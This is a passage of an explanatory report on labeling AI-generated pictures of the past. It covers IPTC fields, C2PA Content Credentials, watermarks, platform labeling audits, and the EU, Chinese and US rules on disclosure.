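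These cases can't show how institutions generally behave. Journalists covered them because Pompeii is world famous, the Founders Museum belongs to the White House, and Aronofsky is a well-known director. A local museum that generated a medieval kitchen would not make the news, whether it wrote a careful caption or none. The cases also include no measurements of what visitors believed afterwards.

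Even a random sample of four would say little about how common a practice is. If none of n randomly chosen institutions marked its guesses, the highest share p of all institutions that could plausibly do so (at the usual 95% level) is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For four institutions, the upper limit p is about 53%, so the result would be compatible with half of all institutions marking their guesses. Getting p below 10% would require 29 institutions, none of which marked its guesses. A researcher could draw them from a national register of museums and ask each for its generated pictures, the captions visitors see, and any record of who checked what.

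The Pompeii case shows that expert supervision, which people often propose as the remedy for unmarked guesswork, does not always prevent it. The park's director and a professor of archaeology supervised the image and had the excavation report, but they published a picture in which the invented tunic looks as certain as the mortar.

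## Provenance records attached to image files

The excavation report lists the software used to make the Pompeii picture, but someone who sees the picture on a phone won't have that report. Software companies and news organisations have developed ways to attach such a list to the image file.

### Caption fields

Image files can hold text that viewers don't normally see, such as a caption, a credit and a copyright notice. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, defines many of these fields. One of them, Digital Source Type, describes how an image was created. IPTC explains that it deliberately left out a term for "deepfake" because the field's terms don't cover anyone's intentions. The table lists four terms that matter for pictures of the past.

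| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A camera recorded a real scene | A photograph of re-enactors cooking in a replica Roman kitchen |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model made the whole image | The Roman street from a one-line prompt |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model added to, corrected or enhanced existing material | A photograph of excavated footings with generated walls above them |
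| compositeSynthetic | Several elements, at least one of them generated | A poster with a site plan, a photograph and a generated figure |

A photograph of re-enactors dressed as Romans correctly gets the term for a real scene, although it doesn't show actual Romans. The term for composites with AI material covers both a family portrait from which a generator removed one scratch and a portrait to which it added a crowd.

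IPTC released version 2025.1 of its photo metadata standard, the current version, in November 2025. It added four fields for AI images, which hold the AI system's name, its version, the prompt and the prompt writer's name. The guidance says not to treat the prompt writer as the image's creator. The designers of the Nervia avatar could have recorded their prompt in one of these fields.

Anyone with free software can change or delete these fields. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) therefore classes them as non-secure metadata. Even so, Google and Meta now use them to decide which images to label as AI-made, according to Rijo's *Explaining IPTC metadata* (2026).

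### How a Content Credential works

A Content Credential is a signed record that makes changes to an image file detectable. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021, writes the standard for these records. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how the standard applies to generated images.

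If an archaeologist generates the Roman street with a program that supports the standard, the program first writes several assertions, C2PA's term for statements about the file. They give the time, the program's name and version, and the source type, here trainedAlgorithmicMedia.

One assertion ties the record to this particular image. It stores a hash, a short string of fixed length that the program computes from the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another image with the same one.

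Next, the program hashes every assertion and lists the results in a document called the claim. Finally, it signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should have. With H for the hash function, the steps are:

h = H(image)

a = H(assertion containing h)

s = Sign(claim containing a)

Checking software works backwards from the signature, using the signer's public key. If someone repainted the shutters, the image would no longer match h. If the forger also replaced h, the assertion would no longer match a, and if the forger replaced a as well, the signature check would fail. The software also checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

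When the archaeologist opens the image of the street in an editing program and removes a cart, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one. After several edits, the file has a chain of records leading back to its creation. According to C2PA, the file usually doesn't contain the older images, so the editing program checks each earlier record when adding it to the file and notes the result. A viewer can learn that an earlier version existed but may not be able to see the cart.

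### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key made these statements about this file, and that the protected data have not changed since. Whether the statements are true depends on the signer. C2PA says that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual". If a museum signs a picture of Roman soldiers patrolling a street, the signature does not prove that soldiers ever patrolled there.

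A genuine key can also be used to sign the wrong picture. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one checking tool still accepted the signature and another rejected it, and neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

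Golaszewski and colleagues found further weaknesses in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard. The rules allow a signer to leave some data outside the hash, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves out location, so the researchers could give a photograph a false location without the checking tool detecting it. They also replaced the time stamp on another image. Historians need to know when and where a photographer took a picture. The researchers regard the standard as promising but not ready for journalism or legal evidence.

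### Invisible watermarks

A watermark puts a signal into the pixels instead of storing data beside them. In a simple version, a program uses a secret key to assign each pixel a value wᵢ of +1 or −1. It then changes the pixel's brightness xᵢ by a tiny amount α:

yᵢ = xᵢ + α · wᵢ

A detector with the same key multiplies each pixel by its value and averages the results:

T = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · yᵢ

T is close to α if the image has a watermark, and close to zero if it doesn't, because the positive and negative terms then almost cancel. Suppose the brightness of an image typically differs from its average by 50 units on a scale of 256, and the detector subtracts that average first. Chance then moves T by about 50/√n. In an image of a million pixels that is 0.05, so a change of one unit per pixel, which is too small to see, produces a signal 20 times the chance variation. If someone crops the image to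 a tenth of its pixels, the signal is still about six times the chance variation, provided that the detector can determine which part of the pattern remains.

Companies now generally train neural networks to add and detect watermarks, which still spread a faint signal over the image. Google's SynthID is the best known. OpenAI agreed in May 2026 to add it to its own images, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*.

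Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular company's software produced or altered the image. It doesn't show how much of the image the software changed, so a real portrait repaired with Gemini could test positive just as an invented one would. Failing to find a watermark proves very little, because many generators use a different one or none. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and detected Google's SynthID watermark in only four.

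Watermarks can also fail under attack. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detection tools from thirteen AI companies in August 2026. It found six and fooled five of them.

The standard allows makers to combine the two methods. If a watermark contains an identifier, software can use it to look up the full Content Credential in an online store after someone has stripped the record from the file. This requires somebody to maintain the store for as long as people share the picture.

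### What happens when people share the file

Three audits from 2025 and 2026 measured how many AI-made files social media platforms labeled after upload. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts on five platforms, which labeled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files in September 2026, though YouTube accepted only the eight videos.

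| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's rise is too large to be chance, but the tests used different tools, so differences between the test files may explain some of it. YouTube's rate is based on only eight videos, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 86%.

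An image without an AI label may still carry a provenance record. Fifteen of the 17 files had machine-readable signs of AI generation when Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded them. ChatGPT's image had an intact Content Credential and a SynthID watermark. Instagram and X labeled it, but TikTok, which had joined C2PA's steering committee two months earlier, did not. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

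Platforms also differ in where they put the label. TikTok and X always showed it directly on the post. Instagram and YouTube sometimes put it only in the description, which takes a click or two to open. In a larger collection of posts by ordinary users, people could see 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's without opening anything.

The researchers then downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone from the files, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. TikTok consistently added a new signed record based on its own label. A generated scene saved from Instagram and posted elsewhere will therefore usually lack the generator's Content Credential.

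Labeling is less common for pictures that users post themselves. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "war", "storm" and "police" and examined 400 of the posts they found. They identified 43 fakes that viewers could take for genuine, only 14 of which had a platform label. The fakes they examined, including some found with AI-related search words, had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers may have missed the most convincing ones.

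None of these audits measured screenshots, but a screenshot is a new file that copies only what is on the screen, so it contains neither the IPTC fields nor the Content Credential of the original. A watermark may survive because it is in the pixels.

Ordinary editing can also invalidate a provenance record. If a user crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the program may leave the old Content Credential in place. The hash then no longer matches the image, and checking software reports a mismatch, just as it would if the user had added a regiment to the scene.

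### A record for a Roman kitchen

Even an intact record describes only an image's origin. C2PA's AI statement has a field for the subject of the content, but it uses the categories of arXiv, a preprint server for physics, computing and related sciences, which has no category for archaeology. No standard field shows which parts of a picture are supported by evidence.

Suppose the excavators find a kitchen behind one of the shops in the Roman street. The base of the hearth survives, and so do enough pieces of a mixing bowl to draw its full shape. All the wood has rotted. The archaeologist generates a picture and asks the site director to review it. The record below adds a source, two grades and the director's comment for each element. The grades follow the seven-level scale used for Verona, on which 1 marks the strongest evidence.

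| Element | Source | Shape | Surface | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearth | Site plan and photographs | 1 | 1 | Matches the plan |
| Mixing bowl | Pottery report | 1 | 1 | Rim too thin |
| Wooden shelf | Carbonised shelves at Herculaneum | 6 | Unsupported | Possible, but no trace on site |
| Cook | None | Unsupported | Unsupported | Not assessed |

The scale's lowest level assumes that a person drew on their own knowledge. "Unsupported" is an added level for details that the generator supplied and nobody had a reason for.

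The entry for the shelf could look like this inside the file:

```
"org.example-museum.evidence": {
  "element": "wooden shelf",
  "region": [{
    "type": "spatial",
    "shape": { "type": "rectangle", "unit": "percent",
               "origin": { "x": 62, "y": 20 },
               "width": 25, "height": 12 }
  }],
  "scale": "Verona, 7 levels, 1 = strongest",
  "source": "Carbonised shelves at Herculaneum",
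  "shape": 6,
  "surface": "unsupported"
}
```

The museum has to invent some of this, but the standard already provides a place for the rest.

| Part of the record | Standard field? |
|---|---|
| AI made the picture, with which program and when | Yes |
| Prompt, starting noise setting and reference images | Yes, as "inputs" to the picture |
| Outline of each element | Yes, as a rectangle, circle or polygon |
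| Source for each element | No, needs a custom statement |
| Grade for each element | No, needs a custom statement |
| Somebody reviewed the picture | Yes, but only for the picture as a whole |
| Who reviewed it and what they checked | Partly, through an extension and a custom statement |

C2PA designed the outlines in its provenance records to show which parts of an image AI had changed, but any statement in a record can have an outline, including a statement the museum adds itself. The record's list of inputs is useful for paradata, the record of the reasoning behind a depiction, although the image may not reflect every input.

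The field for human review is less precise. Google's (2026) technical template for C2PA's AI statement lists three levels of human involvement: "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated". The kitchen image would qualify as "human_validated" even though the director found a fault in the bowl and didn't assess the cook.

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, the standard does not normally attribute statements that a person types in to the signer. The director can use an extension, described in the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, that adds a named person's own signature to chosen statements. She could sign her comments on the hearth, bowl and shelf, and leave the rest for the museum to sign.

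Checking software can confirm that nobody has altered these custom statements, but it may not display them clearly or show that 6 means weak evidence. On the Byzantium 1200 scale, 6 would mean fairly strong evidence. Museums would need to agree on one field name and one scale before any program could turn the grades into coloured outlines. Until they do, and as long as platforms strip the record, the museum should also publish the table on a web page and put the main points in the caption.

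### Signing photographs that are real

Archives can use the same technology to sign their scans, so that people can identify genuine images even if generated ones circulate without labels. The Global Authentic Memory Initiative's pilots at Dachau and Flossenbürg are based on this idea. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) describes a working group on C2PA for government, libraries, archives and museums that the Library of Congress has run since January 2025. Murray and Potter (2025) list documenting an institution's care of particular digital copies as one use of C2PA, because people often share these copies and sometimes alter them.

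An archive scans a photograph, records details such as the catalogue number and scanning date, and signs them together with the hash of the scan. When a cropped or colourised copy appears on Facebook with a false caption, a historian can compare it with the signed scan. Northwestern University Libraries have considered storing the record either inside the downloaded file or at a linked address. A linked record would let staff update the information later, for example when a researcher identifies a person in the photograph.

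Signatures may not last as long as archives do. Golaszewski and colleagues show an image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of C2PA that passed a check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A trusted time stamp should let software verify a signature after its certificate has expired, but the researchers were able to replace these time stamps. An archive should therefore keep its own list of hashes, as many already do to detect damaged files, and expect to sign its scans again.

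Signing also makes unsigned photographs look less trustworthy, much as AI labels make unlabeled pictures look more authentic. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that it doesn't want a two-tier system. A family album or a small archive in a poor country may never have signed scans of its photographs, but they are no less genuine.

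A signature on an archive's scan covers only what happened to the file after the scan was made. In a photograph from the 1930s, Stalin walks beside a canal with Nikolai Yezhov, the head of his secret police. After Yezhov fell from power, Soviet censors replaced him with water in a new version. An archive that owns prints of both versions could scan and sign each one, and both files would pass verification. A forger could also print an AI-generated camp scene on old photographic paper and donate it to an archive. If the archive accepted the print, it would sign an accurate scan of a fake photograph.

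Archivists judge a print by examining its paper and chemistry, looking for the negative, and tracing the print's owners. Temmermans, Fresa and colleagues (2026) note in *JPEG Trust CEPIC 2026 Panel* that people have traditionally tied an object's authenticity to its history and material. A scan preserves neither, but the archive can include its findings in the scan's signed record, for example "print from the photographer's estate, negative examined" or "date given by the donor, not confirmed".

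## Legal duties to label

Companies could once choose whether their image generators marked the files they produced, and most users could choose whether to disclose that they had used AI. China removed much of that choice in September 2025, and the European Union did the same in August 2026. The EU rules are more informative about depictions of the past because the European Commission, the EU's executive, has published worked examples that include a Holocaust video, a documentary and an ancient city.

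### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider, who develops or supplies an AI system, must mark the images, video, audio and text the system generates in a form that software can read, and give people a way to detect the mark. Signed records and watermarks both count. A deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, must tell viewers they are being shown a deep fake by the time they first see it. The provider's hidden mark doesn't fulfil the deployer's duty, because viewers would need a special tool to find it.

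If a museum generated a Roman street with ChatGPT, OpenAI would be the provider and the museum the deployer. Neither would have to record why the walls are red. Providers don't even have to keep a file's full history, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Deep fakes generated before 2 August need no label, so the Pompeii park can keep showing its April picture of the man with the mortar without one. The Commission treats texts differently. A deployer who wrote a text with AI in July and publishes it in September may have to label it.

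Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a private heritage park with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, are mainly responsible for enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

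People who post deep fakes for their own amusement have no duty to label them. That exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Many makers of invented Holocaust scenes appear to earn money this way. Living in Pakistan doesn't exempt them, because the Act covers deployers abroad who foresee an audience in the EU, and the Commission counts posting on the open internet as foreseeing one. The owner of such a page is legally required to label every realistic camp scene, but a German authority would struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous account on another continent.

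Facebook has no such duty for pictures that others make and post, because a platform that only hosts content isn't a deployer. The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings among the measures that the largest platforms may take against serious risks, but it leaves them other options. The memorials' demand that platforms label or remove every AI image goes well beyond either law.

### The Code of Practice and its icons

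Article 50 doesn't specify what a label should look like, so the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups and governments, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. Authorities will check signatories against the Code, while non-signatories have to show that their own methods are adequate.

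Providers who sign use two layers of marking, a signed record and an invisible watermark. Deployers who sign put the letters "AI" on the picture, or make them appear to be on it, where viewers notice them without clicking. A video needs the label at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people join late or share clips. The documentary producers gave the same reason for not relying on a single notice.

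The Code comes with three free icons. One has the letters "AI" with the word "generated", for content made wholly by AI, another has the letters with "modified", and the third has only the letters. In user tests, people noticed and understood the versions with a word better. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* says that the icons are optional but the duty to label is not. The law firm Philip Lee gives a real photograph of an empty apartment that AI has furnished as an example of "modified" content. A photograph of excavated footings with generated walls above them would get the same icon.

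"Modified" covers both a depiction of a street in which everything but the footings is invented and a portrait in which one face has changed. An early draft of the Code had a more detailed scheme that separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content, but the European Commission reported that the second draft dropped it completely.

The Code encourages signatories to add a second layer of information that explains what the AI changed, such as a face. For the street, this could read "everything above the footings", so visitors would know roughly where the guesses begin. However, this layer is voluntary, and it covers what the software did, which isn't always the part the evidence leaves uncertain. For example, the generator may have drawn a red wall that matches plaster excavators found, while the museum's illustrator may have guessed at the shutters and added them by hand.

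### What counts as a deep fake of the past

The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as any image, audio or video that AI has made or altered, if it resembles "existing" people, animals, objects, places or events and would falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission adopted its guidelines on this definition on 20 July 2026 (C(2026) 5054). They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators will probably start from them.

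The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anything that exists, can plausibly exist or "could have plausibly existed". The term therefore covers dead people and lost buildings, which a narrower reading would exclude, and even an invented shopkeeper in an invented Roman town. It doesn't cover a dragon or an elephant driving a car. The Commission's explanation of "events" mentions scenes that evoke historical events.

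Whether content is a deep fake depends on how it would appear to the people likely to see it, given its setting and what they expect. The maker doesn't have to intend to deceive. If children or older people are likely to be in the audience, content that would mislead only them can still be a deep fake. A photographic look makes content more likely to qualify but isn't decisive.

Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still disclose a deep fake, but they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Where content both informs and entertains, the Commission says the informative character "should always prevail", and the ordinary label applies.

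The table applies these rules to six pictures. The Commission discusses most of them, and the remaining entries are inferences from its definitions.

| Picture | Machine-readable mark | Visible notice |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Holocaust video on social media | Yes | Full label, if the poster is a professional or earns from it regularly |
| Invented scene in a documentary | Yes, on the final output | Full label in most cases |
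| Digital replica of a dead actor in a feature film | Yes, on the final output | Lighter notice, for example in the credits |
| Cartoon made from a historical photograph | Yes, because the style changes | None |
| Real actors in front of a generated ancient city | Yes, on the final output | None |
| Colourised photograph | None, unless the meaning changes | Not settled |

The Commission gives realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on public social media as an example of content that does not qualify for the lighter rule. It also lists untruthful portrayals of people, places or events in documentaries among the uses likely to mislead. A documentary may occasionally qualify as evidently creative, but a film-maker who generates footage of a meeting that nobody filmed should expect to label it. A re-enactment of the same meeting by actors needs no label, even if the costumes are inaccurate.

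The depiction of the dead actor is a deep fake within a work of fiction. The Code allows a notice in the credits, but this seems to conflict with the rule that viewers must be told about a deep fake when they first see it, because end credits appear afterward. EU data protection law covers only living people, so any claim by the actor's heirs depends mainly on national law.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has little to do with accuracy. Many people get their picture of ancient Rome from films, but if real actors walk past a generated forum with the wrong temples, the Commission regards the forum as ordinary film scenery and asks for no visible notice.

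### Colourised photographs

The Commission lists converting a black-and-white image to colour as an edit that needs no machine-readable mark, alongside removing red-eye and dust spots. Yet colouring an old photograph adds information that the photograph doesn't contain. A common formula for turning a colour into a shade of grey is:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

A red coat with red, green and blue values of 200, 60 and 44, on a scale from 0 to 255, gives a grey of about 100, and so does a blue coat with values of 60, 100 and 206. Software that colours the coat has to work out three numbers from one. Old film makes the problem worse, because many early types barely responded to red light, so a red coat could look almost black. Unless someone supplies evidence such as a uniform regulation or the surviving coat, the colour is a guess.

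The same guidelines require a mark when AI alters a person's skin colour. The better argument is that this covers a program that colours a grey photograph and gives a dark-skinned soldier pale skin, because the program has changed how the picture represents him and the exemption covers only edits that leave the meaning substantially intact. A provider could make the weaker argument that a grey photograph has no skin colour to alter.

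The exempt list also includes completing the edges of an image, which the Archival Producers Alliance warns about. Inserting people or objects requires a mark if it changes the image's meaning, so adding a watchtower would require one, but adding grass probably would not.

A program can't easily detect when its own edit has crossed that line. Converting a portrait to black and white is exempt, but Gemini left out Margaret Thompson's brooch while converting hers. Marking every output would be safer for a provider. If a provider relies on the exemption instead, platforms that look for marks will find none, and a colourised photograph may circulate without any notice. The genealogists' rule, a visible label on every historical image that AI has modified, is stricter than the law here.

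### The Roman street in law

A British museum falls outside the Act unless it aims its pictures at people in the EU, for instance on a public website. A museum in Cologne that generates a photorealistic picture of a Roman street and hangs it in a gallery is a deployer. The street could plausibly have existed, so the picture is a deep fake if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

The museum can argue that its reconstruction of Roman Cologne wouldn't appear authentic. The Commission ties authenticity to how content came about, and adults know that Roman Cologne was never photographed. Visitors also expect museums to show reconstructions. The Commission's examples support this argument. It exempts AI-generated ancient cities shown behind real actors, as well as a science programme in which a presenter walks through mountains while an AI animation behind them shows how far the glaciers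 once reached. That programme informs its audience about the past, much as the museum does.

The opposing argument relies on the phrase "authentic or truthful" in the definition. Content can be a deep fake because it falsely appears truthful, even if everyone knows how it was made, and the Commission connects truthfulness with factual correctness. Visitors trust a museum to have checked its facts, so they may assume the shutters are based on evidence. The audience includes school groups, and young children may not know when photography began. Unlike the glacier animation, which uses measured positions of the ice, the shutters aren't based on measurements. Because the picture is meant to inform, the museum couldn't claim the lighter rule for creative works.

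A difficulty remains with "falsely". If no evidence settles what the shopfronts looked like, an authority can't prove that the shutters are wrong. It could still argue that the picture as a whole is. Take a street with 25 guessed details, each with a generous 90% chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07

The depiction of the street is therefore about 93% likely to contain at least one error, though nobody can say where. The authority could also argue that the depiction is false because it presents a guess as fact.

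The case for a label is stronger when the picture is displayed without a caption or shared online by itself, and weaker when a panel beside it explains that it is a reconstruction. No court has settled the question. A cautious museum will add the label, even though it takes up a line of text and will raise some doubt about the road, since the experiments on labels found that they lower belief in true claims as well as false ones.

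On this reading, the museum's picture of the street is a deep fake because visitors may believe its invented details. But the law requires the museum to disclose only that AI made or altered the picture, not which details are invented. An artist who painted the same street with the same shutters would not have to disclose anything. An AI-written wall text needs no label if a curator checks it and the museum takes editorial responsibility, but the Act has no such exception for pictures, even if the excavators checked every stone.

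### China's labels and its campaign against altered dramas

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible notices on generated content that could confuse the public, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. A national standard requires the visible text on an image to be at least 5% of the length of its shortest side, or 54 pixels when that side is 1,080 pixels. The EU's Code sets no minimum size.

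The Chinese measures also place duties on more parties than Article 50 does. Anyone who posts generated content must declare it, including private individuals. Platforms must check uploads for hidden marks and tell viewers whether a picture is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or only suspected of it. These labels indicate how certain the picture's origin is, not how accurate it is, so a carefully researched image of a Tang dynasty market would carry the same notice as one generated without any research.

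CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, announced a separate campaign against the content of "AI mashup" videos, which the National Radio and Television Administration would spend January 2026 removing. The campaign targeted altered versions of television dramas based on the four great classical novels, on historical and revolutionary subjects, and on heroes and role models. The criteria include seriously departing from the spirit of the original and distorting it in ways that lead to misconceptions about history and national identity. None of the published criteria depends on whether a video has an AI label.

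Platforms removed more than 23,000 videos in that month and penalised over 100 accounts, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026), and the total removed had reached nearly 29,000 by 31 March. The campaign has since become permanent. Later figures from 李 (2026), a state television reporter, put removals at nearly 13,000 in September (*9月清理“AI魔改”违规视频近1.3万条 处置违规账号30余个*), more than 11,000 in October (*持续整治“AI魔改” 10月清理违规视频1.1万余条*) and nearly 9,400 in November (*持续整治“AI魔改” 11月清理违规视频近9400条*). The fall could mean that people are making fewer such videos or that platforms are finding fewer. The numbers come from only some of the main platforms, and nobody has published how many videos the platforms examined.

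Many of the targeted videos were jokes. Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, describes the Monkey King riding a motorcycle and the third-century strategist Zhuge Liang eating a durian during a battle, and reports that the authorities called such videos a "desecration". The durian is an anachronism, but it would mislead hardly anyone.

The regulator judges videos by their fidelity to the drama and the novel, not to the historical evidence. In the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, Zhuge Liang scares off an army by opening the gates of an undefended city and calmly playing a zither on the wall. Historians generally regard the episode as fiction. A video that altered the television version to show what probably happened would be closer to the evidence but would depart from the spirit of the original, so a platform applying the criteria might remove it.

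*不搞『一刀切』，旨在规范引导成长* (2026), from the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily (人民日报), recommends that creators keep their prompts, settings and records of changes so they can defend themselves in copyright disputes. The same records would give historians a good start on paradata.

### State laws in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires labels on generated pictures of the past, but state laws cover parts of the problem. California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 2025 amendment moved the start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show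 users any provenance data they detect. This would address the audits' finding that platforms read a file's record without displaying it.

Under this law, the user still chooses whether to include a visible label. PragerU could use a Californian company's software to generate another AI depiction of John Adams speaking and leave the label off.

Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, meaning generated people who aren't recognisable as anyone real. A generated centurion advertising a theme park would probably need a notice, but one in a museum would not.

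In California, anyone who uses a dead person's digital replica in a film or recording without the heirs' consent may owe at least $10,000. The law applies for 70 years after the death, so it does not cover figures such as John Adams, who died in 1826. Documentaries and historical or biographical portrayals are exempt, even if partly fictional, unless the maker intends to create, and does create, the false impression of an authentic recording. Under this exemption, a historian can portray a politician in a way the family dislikes. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has no such test of intent.

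### Who decides what is accurate

A regulator that removes inaccurate pictures of the past has to decide what happened, and in China, contradicting that decision can carry criminal penalties. China Daily quotes a warning that serious cases of AI alteration, especially those involving heroic martyrs, could be crimes. In an earlier case that did not involve AI, a Nanjing court jailed the blogger Qiu Ziming for eight months in 2021 after he questioned the official number of Chinese soldiers killed in a border clash with India. Someone who published an AI-generated video showing more deaths than the official count would run the same risk, even if evidence supported the higher number.

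Democracies also enforce historical facts. German law makes it a crime to deny or play down the Nazi genocide publicly in a way that could disturb the peace. An AI label is no defence, because under the Commission's guidelines labelling doesn't make unlawful content lawful. The German rule is easier to justify than a general duty of accuracy because it covers one of the best-documented events in history, independent courts apply it, and it makes exceptions for teaching, research and art. Hardly any of these reasons would apply to a rule about Roman shutters, or about Neanderthals, whom specialists misjudged for decades.

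American courts are warier still. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, partly because the government could answer such lies with the truth, for example by publishing a list of the real recipients. By the same reasoning, publishing an archive's genuine photographs would do more to counter false ones than censorship would.

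Article 50 mostly avoids requiring authorities to judge historical accuracy. According to the recitals to the Code, the label is meant to tell people only that AI made or changed the content, not whether the content is trustworthy. An authority may still have to judge factual correctness when it decides whether something falsely appears truthful, and a product regulator has no particular expertise in history. But if it wrongly decides against a museum, the museum has to add a label or pay a fine and can still display the picture.

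Because of this caution, the law hardly regulates conjecture. The EU, Chinese and Californian labelling rules all require somebody to disclose or record that AI was involved, but none requires anyone to mark which parts of a picture are guesses. A regulator could require this without deciding what happened. For a picture of a Roman street, a museum would only have to state its grounds for the road and admit that it has none for the shutters, and an official could check that the statement was there without knowing anything about Rome. For now, the closest the EU comes is the optional second layer behind the icon, where a deployer may explain what the AI changed.
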